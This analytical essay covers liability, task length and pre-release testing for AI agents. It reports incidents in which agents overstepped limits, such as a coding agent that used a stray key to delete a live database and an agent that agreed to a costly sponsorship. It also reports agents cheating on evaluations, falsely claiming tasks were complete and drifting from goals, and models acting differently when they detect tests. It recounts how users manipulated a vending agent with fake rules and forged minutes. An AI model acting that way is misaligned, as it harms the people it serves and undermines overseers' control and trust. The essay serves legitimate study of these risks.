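In April 2026, a Cursor programming agent running on a Claude model ran into a problem with its access credentials at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that the agent found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Most people would call a human contractor careless for doing the same thing.

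But nobody can sue the agent, so a court would have to decide whether a person or company had been careless. It might consider whoever left a key with such wide powers where the agent could read it, Cursor, which made the harness, or Anthropic, which made the model. Each could say that they hadn't foreseen this sequence of steps and that someone else was better placed to prevent it. A strict liability claim over a defective product doesn't require finding a careless party.

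*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes tracing fault to people through an AI system's behaviour. A court would examine the goals the system pursued as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of what people could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. It would then map how developers, deployers, users and other AI systems each contributed to the harm. The proposal is strongest on safeguards, because a missing check in a harness usually reflects somebody's decision or oversight. Goals are less reliable evidence, since an agent may pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

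Courts have other ways to help victims. Gabison and Xian note that when a system is too opaque to examine, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which makes negligence work much like strict liability. If several companies contributed to the harm and their shares can't be separated, a court may also let the victim collect the full amount from any one of them.

A related objection is that liability can't deter software. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* observes that AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter them. The usual reply is that legal duties fall on the people and firms behind the agent. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, supports this reply. PYMNTS reports that defendants who built, changed or used an AI can no longer blame it for the harm. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

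Deterrence may work even better with AI agents than with human employees, because a provider can correct every copy of an agent at once, while a firm that disciplines one careless bookkeeper can only hope that the others take notice. Making the workshop pay for every mistake would put much of the pressure on a business that can't retrain the model.

None of this helps when the responsible person can't be found. Seán Boddy and colleagues worry about agents whose principal is hidden or, worse, that have no principal, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law can't solve this problem alone. The law first needs ways to identify who is responsible for an agent and, where large sums or serious risks are involved, to make sure money is available for victims.

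### What a careful agent does

Even when the company being sued is solvent, the judge needs a standard for deciding whether its agent acted carefully. Bookkeepers have had centuries to develop practices their peers recognise as careful, but AI purchasing agents have not. PYMNTS reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that conduct which passes as reasonable today may look negligent once the industry settles on its standards.

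Courts can require a precaution before an industry adopts it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tug owners didn't yet supply radios, but a federal appeals court held the owners responsible anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge could likewise decide that a provider should verify changed bank details even if its competitors don't yet do so.

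People can also write standards for agents in advance. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) reject applying agency law directly to software but would use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Engineers can enforce some of its rules more firmly than a court could. A human buyer with a $500 limit can still sign a $900 order and face the consequences later, whereas a payment system can refuse any request above the limit. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both in training.

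For the purchasing agent, such a standard might include the following rules:

| Duty of a human agent | Rule for the purchasing agent | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within your authority | Pay nothing above $500 without the manager's approval | Payments and approvals |
| Ask when instructions are unclear | Ask before replacing a product that the manager named | The question and her answer |
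| Report facts the principal would want to know | Tell the manager about any change to a supplier's bank details before using them | The time of the message and of the next payment |
| Put the principal's interests first | Never favour a supplier because it pays the provider | Reasons for each choice, and any commission |

The spending limit would not have stopped the $420 theft, because the payment was within the agent's authority. The rule about reporting changed bank details would have given the manager fifteen days to phone the supplier. Such rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, so a court would still need a general idea of reasonable care for everything else.

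A court would also have to decide whether to judge each action or the agent's whole record. Suppose again that 10,000 firms receive 50,000 changes to bank details in a year, and that 500 are forgeries. If human clerks would miss 50 of them and the agent misses ten, the agent is clearly safer overall. But one of those ten emails might have misspelt the supplier's name, which almost any clerk would have noticed. A human professional can't excuse an obvious lapse by pointing to a good record, so a court that applied the same rule to the agent would make the provider pay for that theft. A court that looked only at the provider's decision to offer the agent might find that decision reasonable. The stricter approach wouldn't discourage many providers, since even paying for all ten thefts would cost only $4,200 a year.

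## Whether work can be kept in bounded pieces

A month of purchasing for the joinery workshop is both one long job and a few dozen short ones, such as placing an order or paying a bill. Drexler hoped that people could get the results of long jobs from systems that do only short ones. Ngo doubted that services weak enough to be safe could compete with a single agent. Who is right depends on how short jobs combine and how much valuable work can be divided into them.

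### How short calls become a long process

Every call to a language model ends, usually within seconds or minutes. In symbols, one step of an agent looks like this:

(action, new notes) = *f*(observation, old notes)

The observation might be an email, and the action might be an order for glue. The harness saves the new notes and supplies them as the old notes in the next call.

Suppose that on day 2 the purchasing agent reads about rising timber prices and adds "Find a cheaper timber supplier" to its notes. That call ends within ten seconds. In a later call, the agent reads the note, asks a merchant for a price and records that an answer is due. On day 6, in another call, it reads the merchant's answer, promises a trial order and notes the promise. The search continues until the agent deletes the original note, which nothing requires it to do. Although every call finished on time, the workshop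 now has a project that nobody assigned and has promised an order without anyone's approval.

Taken alone, *f* always stops. The process continues only if *f* is called again with the notes, because a call without them starts afresh, and the notes are a file that does nothing until a call reads it.

Drexler's argument that a translator has no use for power holds only if developers score each call separately. If they score an agent on a month of purchasing, training favours notes that help later calls, even if each call is short. Developers who want an agent to do long jobs well have an obvious reason to score it that way.

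OpenClaw, a personal agent, has both the notes and the repeated calls. According to Yao, it can send messages on its user's behalf through services such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the model remembers only what the program saves to disk. A file of long-term facts and decisions goes into the prompt at the start of each session, and daily notes hold more recent details. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important. A background process called "dreaming" later moves selected daily notes into the long-term file. The agent can also create "standing intents", instructions that take effect when a particular event occurs.

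The repeated calls come from a schedule. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the standard setup creates a "proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes, or 1,440 times in a 30-day month. During each run, the agent can rewrite the scratch notes that the next run will read. A check that finds nothing to report can finish without sending a message. The series has no end unless the user permanently deletes the check. Each check could look like one of Drexler's bounded services, but the agent as a whole has no set result or deadline.

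### How long a task agents can complete

Agents can now complete some tasks longer than a few minutes, so that limit no longer forces people to keep the pieces small. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tracked this progress. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, and gave the same tasks to models released since 2019. For each model they then fitted a curve of this form:

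chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *b* were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 92% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

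The horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. By February 2026 it was around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a figure also given in a review of the research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of four months for the chart that METR replaced in November 2026.

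METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. It adds that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. An OpenClaw agent with a ten-minute horizon could run for a year. The human times used to measure difficulty come from skilled people who are new to the project, so someone who knows the code well might need much less time.

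METR's recent measurements are less certain than its earlier ones because its test has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes.

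Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

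METR's choice of tasks matters as much to the dispute between Drexler and Ngo as the trend does. METR looks for work that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. The rising horizon therefore shows that agents are getting better at the sort of work that Ngo thought would be hard to divide among services.

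These are still tidy tasks with answers that a program can check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the rapid gains continued on some tasks, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

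Results from real work are lower too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed at 75% of one difficult kind of programming task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal results with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The comparison uses projected horizons rather than measured ones, so the exact multiples are not very reliable, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

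OpenAI's researchers still divide up much of the work themselves. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) described a system that could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judged which results to pursue. That arrangement looks a lot like Drexler's, but it may last only until agents get better at choosing what to work on, since OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

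### A million steps without a mistake

People can also divide a task much more finely than OpenAI's researchers do. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player must move a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

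In earlier tests, a single model had to write out every move, and it usually failed beyond five or six discs. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned one move and the resulting position, which were passed to the next calls.

Because the pieces were so small, the system could afford to ask for each move several times. It accepted an answer once that answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each call is right with probability *p*, the votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is:

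1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

To get through the whole puzzle, the system has to choose correctly 1,048,575 times in a row, so the overall chance is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a perfect run if calls err 1 time in 1,000 | Chance of a perfect run if calls err 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Practically zero | Practically zero |
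| 2 | 35% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They discarded answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, because these tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong, as did repeated errors on the same steps. The system solved the puzzle without an error, although one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Their formulas predict that the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves if each call to the model makes one move, but exponentially as the number of moves per call increases.

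This result strongly supports Drexler's side, because dividing the work achieved what a more powerful model working alone could not. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, since they wanted to test whether models could carry out instructions. They describe finding good divisions automatically as an open question, and this is the part Ngo doubted. Each move in the puzzle also has one right answer, so the system could count identical votes. That method would be harder to use for designing a footbridge, because two good designs will rarely match.

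Voting also corrects only mistakes that differ between calls. If three calls process the forged email about the glue supplier's bank account, all three will probably copy the thief's number, so the vote won't catch the error.

Ordinary software development is a more favourable example for Drexler. In AI Productivity's summary, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out that a month-long project is rarely one continuous task and usually consists of dozens of smaller ones that agents can do in parallel. She also expects "the whole concept of time horizon" to start breaking down at around 100 hours. Her account suggests that a good deal of work can be divided in practice, provided someone keeps the parts compatible. In a software company, that person is often a senior engineer with years of knowledge of the project, and a company that gives the job to an AI has reintroduced an overseer with a long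 memory.

The experiment also shows that a long process can remain bounded. The 20 discs can be arranged on three pegs in about 3.5 billion ways, but none of these arrangements can express an aim such as "find a cheaper timber supplier". The million calls could therefore pass information to one another but not a new aim. The purchasing agent makes far fewer calls, but it writes its notes in ordinary English, which can express any aim.

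### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who rejected Drexler's approach, has argued that long tasks require more than memory. In a 2023 LessWrong essay, he proposed that being good at long tasks goes together with behaving as if one wants things. He used "want" in a behaviourist sense, meaning that a system keeps returning to the pursuit of a result when something gets in the way, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

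He reasons that nobody can list in advance every late delivery or broken machine in a long project, so a system that finishes such projects must notice when its plan has failed and find another route to the same goal. If it can do this for almost any obstacle, which may include a person trying to stop it, an observer will naturally describe it as wanting that goal. The argument applies whether or not its developers intended the goal.

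Some incidents fit this description. When the programming agent at PocketOS had trouble with its credentials, it found another key and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol got passing scores on METR's tasks by using methods the testers had ruled out. Yao describes a February 2026 case in which a programming agent, set up much like OpenClaw, had a broad assignment to find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog. After a volunteer software maintainer rejected its code, it published a personal attack on him.

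The attack is weaker evidence than it looks, because it did not help get the code accepted and the agent may simply have imitated how angry programmers write online. All these cases became known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents meet an obstacle and stop to ask.

The million-step experiment shows that a task's length alone doesn't require anything like wanting. If someone had moved a disc halfway through, the next call would have applied the same strategy to the new position, and no part of the system would have checked whether the strategy still led to the end. Soares could fairly reply that his argument concerns work with surprises, and the puzzle has none. But that reply narrows his claim to tasks whose obstacles people can't foresee. METR's November results suggest that agents are still weak at some of the most open-ended work, so the hardest test of his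 claim hasn't happened yet.

Even where skill at long tasks and persistence appear together, the link may come from training. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, which could teach both the skill and the habit of getting around any obstacle. A more informative test would compare agents that are equally good at long tasks but were trained differently on obstacles set by people, such as a refused permission. If one of them reliably stopped at a refusal and still dealt with broken machines and late deliveries as well as the others, developers could separate useful persistence from the dangerous kind. Human employees routinely accept refusals while working around other problems, which is some reason to think agents could too.

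Soares's argument also doesn't establish how far the persistence extends. An agent might try five suppliers to get glue by Friday and then no longer want any. It would want the glue in Soares's sense, but only until the kind of deadline that Drexler asked for. The argument is therefore convincing about persistence within a job but much less convincing about persistence beyond it. If an agent keeps notes, what it does after Friday depends heavily on what remains in them and what it still has permission to do.

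### Putting limits back

Engineers can make an agent's work bounded again by limiting its memory, resources or time, but something outside the model has to enforce the limit. OpenClaw advises users to include expiry conditions in notes about permissions, but warns that memory "does not enforce policy". An agent might not follow a note in its prompt that allows payments until Friday, but it can't keep making them with a bank password that expires that day.

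Erasing memory is the most thorough of these limits. If the agent started each order with blank notes, the search for cheaper timber would end with the call in which the agent thought of it. But the agent would also forget which suppliers deliver late, and it might order glue twice, because the stock list doesn't show what is already on its way. Partial erasure also needs care, because some notes can remain. For example, OpenClaw can start a scheduled check with a fresh context, but the check's own scratch notes still go into the prompt.

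A compromise is to replace free notes with a form, much as the puzzle calls passed on only a position and a move. The workshop's form might have spaces for the supplier, item, order date and number of days late, but it would have none for a new bank account or a new project. The agent would lose anything the form's designer hadn't thought of, such as the fact that the timber merchant closes for August.

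OpenClaw instead sorts notes by origin and leaves memory files out of the automatic prompt if its records mark them as untrusted. This would hamper a purchasing agent, because most of the information it needs arrives in emails from outsiders. A strict rule would discard the new price of glue along with the forged account number.

Without a cap on total spending, forty payments that are each within the workshop's $500 limit could cost it $20,000. A monthly cap of $6,000 wouldn't have prevented the $420 theft, but it would have limited what the thief could take by sending more invoices. However, the cap also stops the agent from ordering in the busiest months, when the workshop most needs supplies, unless the manager steps in.

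A cap also limits only the actions it counts. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A cap on payments wouldn't have prevented the sponsorship agreement, because the agent made a promise without paying anything. Recognising a promise in an ordinary email is much harder for software than adding up payments.

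Expiring permissions limit how long an agent can act without renewal. If the workshop's agent lost its access to the bank account every seven days, the manager would have renewed it on day 7 and again on day 14, and the thief would still have got his money on day 19. A narrower permission works better. If the payment system deleted any new supplier account after 48 hours unless the manager confirmed it by phone, the forged details from day 4 would have been gone by day 6. But genuine changes would also wait for her call, so some suppliers would be paid late whenever she was on holiday.

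When a permission expires, the agent can no longer act, but its notes remain. If the manager restores the agent's email access on the first of the next month and the line about a cheaper timber supplier is still in the file, the agent will resume its search where it stopped.

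## Whether tests before release predict what an agent does in use

When the joinery workshop's agent resumes its search for cheaper timber, it acts on a note that did not exist when the provider tested the agent.

Most product safety rules rely on someone examining the product before it is sold. An inspector who tests a kettle in the laboratory learns a good deal about the kettles in the shop, because they are all alike and won't change much. This reasoning applies to an agent only if the agent in use is the same as the one the inspector examined.

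### How the working agent comes to differ from the tested one

The provider could test the purchasing agent by sending it a forged email with new bank details and checking whether any money leaves the account that day. The agent would pass, because it would save the thief's account number in its notes and not use it until an invoice arrived. A tester could send the email and then an invoice, but would first have to think of that pair. Two hundred notes make 19,900 possible pairs, and nobody knows at release what the notes will contain.

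The agent's powers change too. After a good first month, the workshop might raise the agent's spending limit from $500 to $2,000 and let it negotiate with suppliers. The provider might also move it to a newer model. The agent would keep its name and notes, but no earlier test would have covered the new combination of model, notes and powers.

Meanwhile, people outside the workshop learn how the agent behaves. Thieves who find that one copy of the agent accepts a certain kind of email can send the same email to thousands of other firms, so an attack that was rare during testing may become common because it works. Other software can also respond to the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on adaptive pricing programs at German petrol stations, which colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. Testing one station's program alone could easily have missed the collusion.

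### What a small failure rate does over a thousand steps

Even an agent that never changed could look safer in a short test than in a long job. If each step fails with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

At a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, an agent gets through ten steps about 99% of the time but through 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. Lower failure rates delay the decline without preventing it:

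| Steps | 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 failure in 10,000 | 1 failure in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 37% | 90% |

A month of purchasing could easily take an agent 1,000 steps, counting every email it reads and every file it fetches. For a 99% chance of a month without a failure, the agent would have to fail on no more than about 1 in 100,000 steps. To confirm this with 95% confidence, a tester would have to observe about 300,000 steps without a failure. A 100-step test is far too short, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 steps would pass it about nine times out of ten.

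The formula shows how quickly the odds worsen, but it assumes that steps are independent, and real agents can correct their earlier mistakes. If the purchasing agent corrected nine in ten errors before they did harm, its effective failure rate would drop to 0.01%, and its chance of a clean month would rise from 37% to 90%.

Agents can also build on mistakes, because an error in the notes looks like a fact the next time the model reads it. If the first error raised the failure rate of every later step to 10%, the chance of a clean month would still be 37%, since the rate doesn't change until something goes wrong. But a month with any errors would average about 59, compared with between one and two if the steps were independent. Even an accurate failure rate from short tasks therefore isn't enough to predict how a long job will go, and someone has to observe the agent over a long run.

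### A shop that ran for months

The AI testing company Andon Labs had tried models on a simulated vending business before it helped Anthropic put Claude in charge of a real one. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month with a web search tool, a set of notes and a chat channel for customers.

The agent sometimes corrected a mistake and then made it again. An employee questioned whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed, announced that it would get rid of discount codes, and was offering them again within days.

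On March 31, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. After that, the agent went back to normal. Anthropic couldn't explain what had set off the episode or exactly how the agent had recovered, so a tester would have had no obvious way to look for it beforehand.

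Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, from December 2025, covers a phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and Anthropic told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic thought the required checks helped much more than the chief executive did.

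The trial at the *Wall Street Journal* shows most clearly how the people around an agent can change what it does. Joanna Stern, the reporter who stocked the machine, described it in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. At first only a few colleagues could talk to the agent, and it followed its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent and got it to declare a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Another cited a fake company rule, and the agent stopped charging for anything. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the resulting loss of more than $1,000 to Anthropic's improved system, but Stern's account places it in the first week, when the older version was still in use.

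The improved version took over after that week and for a time refused to lower its prices. It then accepted forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's powers, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its instructions more easily because its context window had filled up. They may be right, but pressure from customers had grown over the same period, so the trial can't separate the two causes. The customers were also trying to break the agent, and the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic sells.

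Project Vend offers some evidence that testing an agent with real customers can predict the kind of failure that will occur later, though not the form it will take. In the first phase, a month of such testing showed Anthropic's staff that the agent was too eager to please, and the same weakness caused it to fail at the *Journal* that November. Anthropic had less confidence in simulations, which it said "only get you so far".

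Agents' powers have meanwhile grown, and a test of how well an agent stocks a fridge is little use for judging how it will treat employees. During the second phase, the vending agent offered a member of staff $10 an hour to guard the fridge, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 an Andon Labs agent had hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco, with Andon Labs as their formal employer.

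### Agents that lose track of their goals

An agent can also move away from its original goal during a long job, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a fictional investment fund, repeating each experiment 20 times. A model might have the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, profit, though none directly told it to switch.

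The drift score was the fall in the proportion of money that went into suitable stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to make profits. Adding that this was the model's only goal removed most of the drift.

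That remedy failed in a harder version of the test, in which the agent had to pursue profit and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they tended to keep doing so after the switch, usually by failing to sell stocks they should no longer have held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64.

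Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the history with one repeated word produced much less drift, so length alone did not explain it. Replacing the agent's past actions with gibberish produced more, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

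Newer models passed the original test within a year. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any of the newer models they tested. They then gave these models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and asked them to take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the investment experiments. In a second simulation, where the agent set the order of the queue in an emergency room, most of the models recovered well.

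Some agents therefore correct an error they inherit while others build on it, and the same model can do either in different surroundings. The workshop would face a similar problem if its provider upgraded the agent, because the new model would start from the old one's notes. The match isn't exact, since Menon and colleagues passed on a full history rather than notes. But a provider that tested the new model only with blank notes would miss this kind of fault.

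Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested programming agents on 12 tasks in a row and ran each experiment ten times. In one experiment, the agent had a standing rule to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code gave reasons to keep the check. GPT-5 mini never deliberately broke the rule on the first task, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run, so a test that stopped after one task would have missed the violations.

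In that case the agent disobeyed by being more careful about security, which many employers would forgive. Grok Code Fast 1, however, moved away from a rule that protected privacy. Two of the three models rarely broke the rule about the security check, and the programs were small and the choices artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary programming. The rise in rule-breaking over time matters more, because an agent's behavior in its first hour may poorly predict its behavior in the second.

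### Two weeks of open access

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenClaw agents in conditions closer to everyday use. The agents had persistent memory and email accounts, and they could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The eleven main case studies include agents that obeyed people with no authority over them, disclosed private information and damaged their own systems. Several agents reported that they had finished a job when they hadn't.

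The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how often agents fail. The software was at an early stage, and people prompted most of what the agents did. The agents resisted many attacks, including some attempts to recruit them into attacking other agents. But several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, so a few failed attacks are weak evidence that an agent is safe.

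Two of the agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher asked each to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When the agents later exchanged summaries of their work in a shared channel, the one that had refused warned the other about the request, and the other said it would stop complying. Testing the model could not have predicted both answers. In this case the conversation made the second agent more cautious, so testing it beforehand would have given the wrong idea of how it behaved afterwards.

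### What the AI Act checks before and after sale

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems largely by their intended purpose. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products that EU law already regulates, and systems intended for certain uses in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

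The purchasing agent would probably fall outside this group. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agent to the laws that apply to them. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments isn't normally high-risk unless it also assesses creditworthiness, but an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The purchasing agent would therefore be doing high-risk work if the workshop's manager asked it to sort applications for a joiner's job.

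Whether the provider had to prepare for that depends on what it told customers. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's other materials make such uses look feasible and foreseeable.

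Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and its design must allow human oversight. EU law already requires similar checks for products such as machinery.

Other duties continue after the sale. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, monitor its performance, and report and investigate serious incidents. Deployers must monitor the system and keep its logs. Authorities can demand documents, inspect premises and order a recall. The provider must also repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

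When an agent adapts as it works, it is hard to say when ordinary learning becomes a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a full list of what the agent can do, which systems and data it touches, and whom it affects. This advice makes sense for any agent, because permissions are much easier to list than possible behaviours.

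None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because in June 2026 the EU postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed areas and until August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must evaluate them for risks to society at large. A voluntary code on how to comply calls for testing models with tools attached and looking for unexpected behaviour. This is closer to how agents work than testing a model one question at a time.

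### The case against regulating artefacts

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is wrong to treat models and systems as separate technical objects whose risks a provider can identify in advance. An agent's risks depend heavily on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change after the sale. If the workshop lets its agent sign contracts, the danger increases but the provider's duties may stay the same.

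They also find the Act's standards a poor fit for agents. Accuracy makes sense as a standard for a system that labels images, because each label is right or wrong. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and often no single answer is correct. Robustness suits agents better, but the Act mostly treats it as resistance to technical faults, with remedies such as backup systems. An agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy may have no technical fault.

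The duties that continue after a sale also have gaps. Providers have to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. They have to report a serious incident only if someone can establish a causal link to the system, which is difficult when a model, an outside tool and a customer's settings all contributed. Regulators rely heavily on documents that may be out of date soon after they arrive. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer authorities to have a continuing view of how agents behave, but in late 2025 the EU's AI Office had only 125 staff for all its work.

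The critique is most convincing about classification, because an agent's intended purpose is a poor guide to what it will do if it has general abilities and a customer finds new uses for it. It is less convincing as an objection to the Act's overall approach, since the Act already requires continuing risk management and a new assessment after major changes. Regulators could apply these rules to an agent's notes and permissions as well as to its code. That would still not help the workshop, because its agent is not high-risk and so these rules don't cover it.

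### What release tests are good for

Many dangerous faults are the same in every copy of an agent and do not change from day to day. Suppose the harness has a bug that sends a duplicate payment for one order in a hundred. A test of 500 orders has a 99.3% chance of exposing it, and could run overnight in a closed environment with simulated money. The provider could then fix the harness before any of its 10,000 customers lost money.

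Release tests can also be longer and more realistic than they often are. Menon and colleagues recommend long simulations before deployment and close monitoring afterwards. A provider could start some tests with a month of old notes, including a few false ones, and see whether the agent notices the errors. It could also invite skeptical outsiders to spend two weeks trying to fool the agent.

Providers can repeat the tests when something important changes, such as the model, the tools or the spending limit. Agents are easier to retest than people in one respect, because their notes are files that can be copied, unlike a person's memory. On day 10, nine days before the theft, a tester can copy the workshop agent's notes into a sandbox, send an invoice from the glue supplier and see which account the agent tries to pay. The real agent keeps working in the meantime.

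Retesting also has limits. No firm can run a full set of tests after every email, so somebody has to decide which changes require a retest, and a new bank account in the notes may seem too minor. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some of their transcripts that models had done so. A test that uses a copy of a real firm's notes should be harder to recognise than one that uses an invented company.

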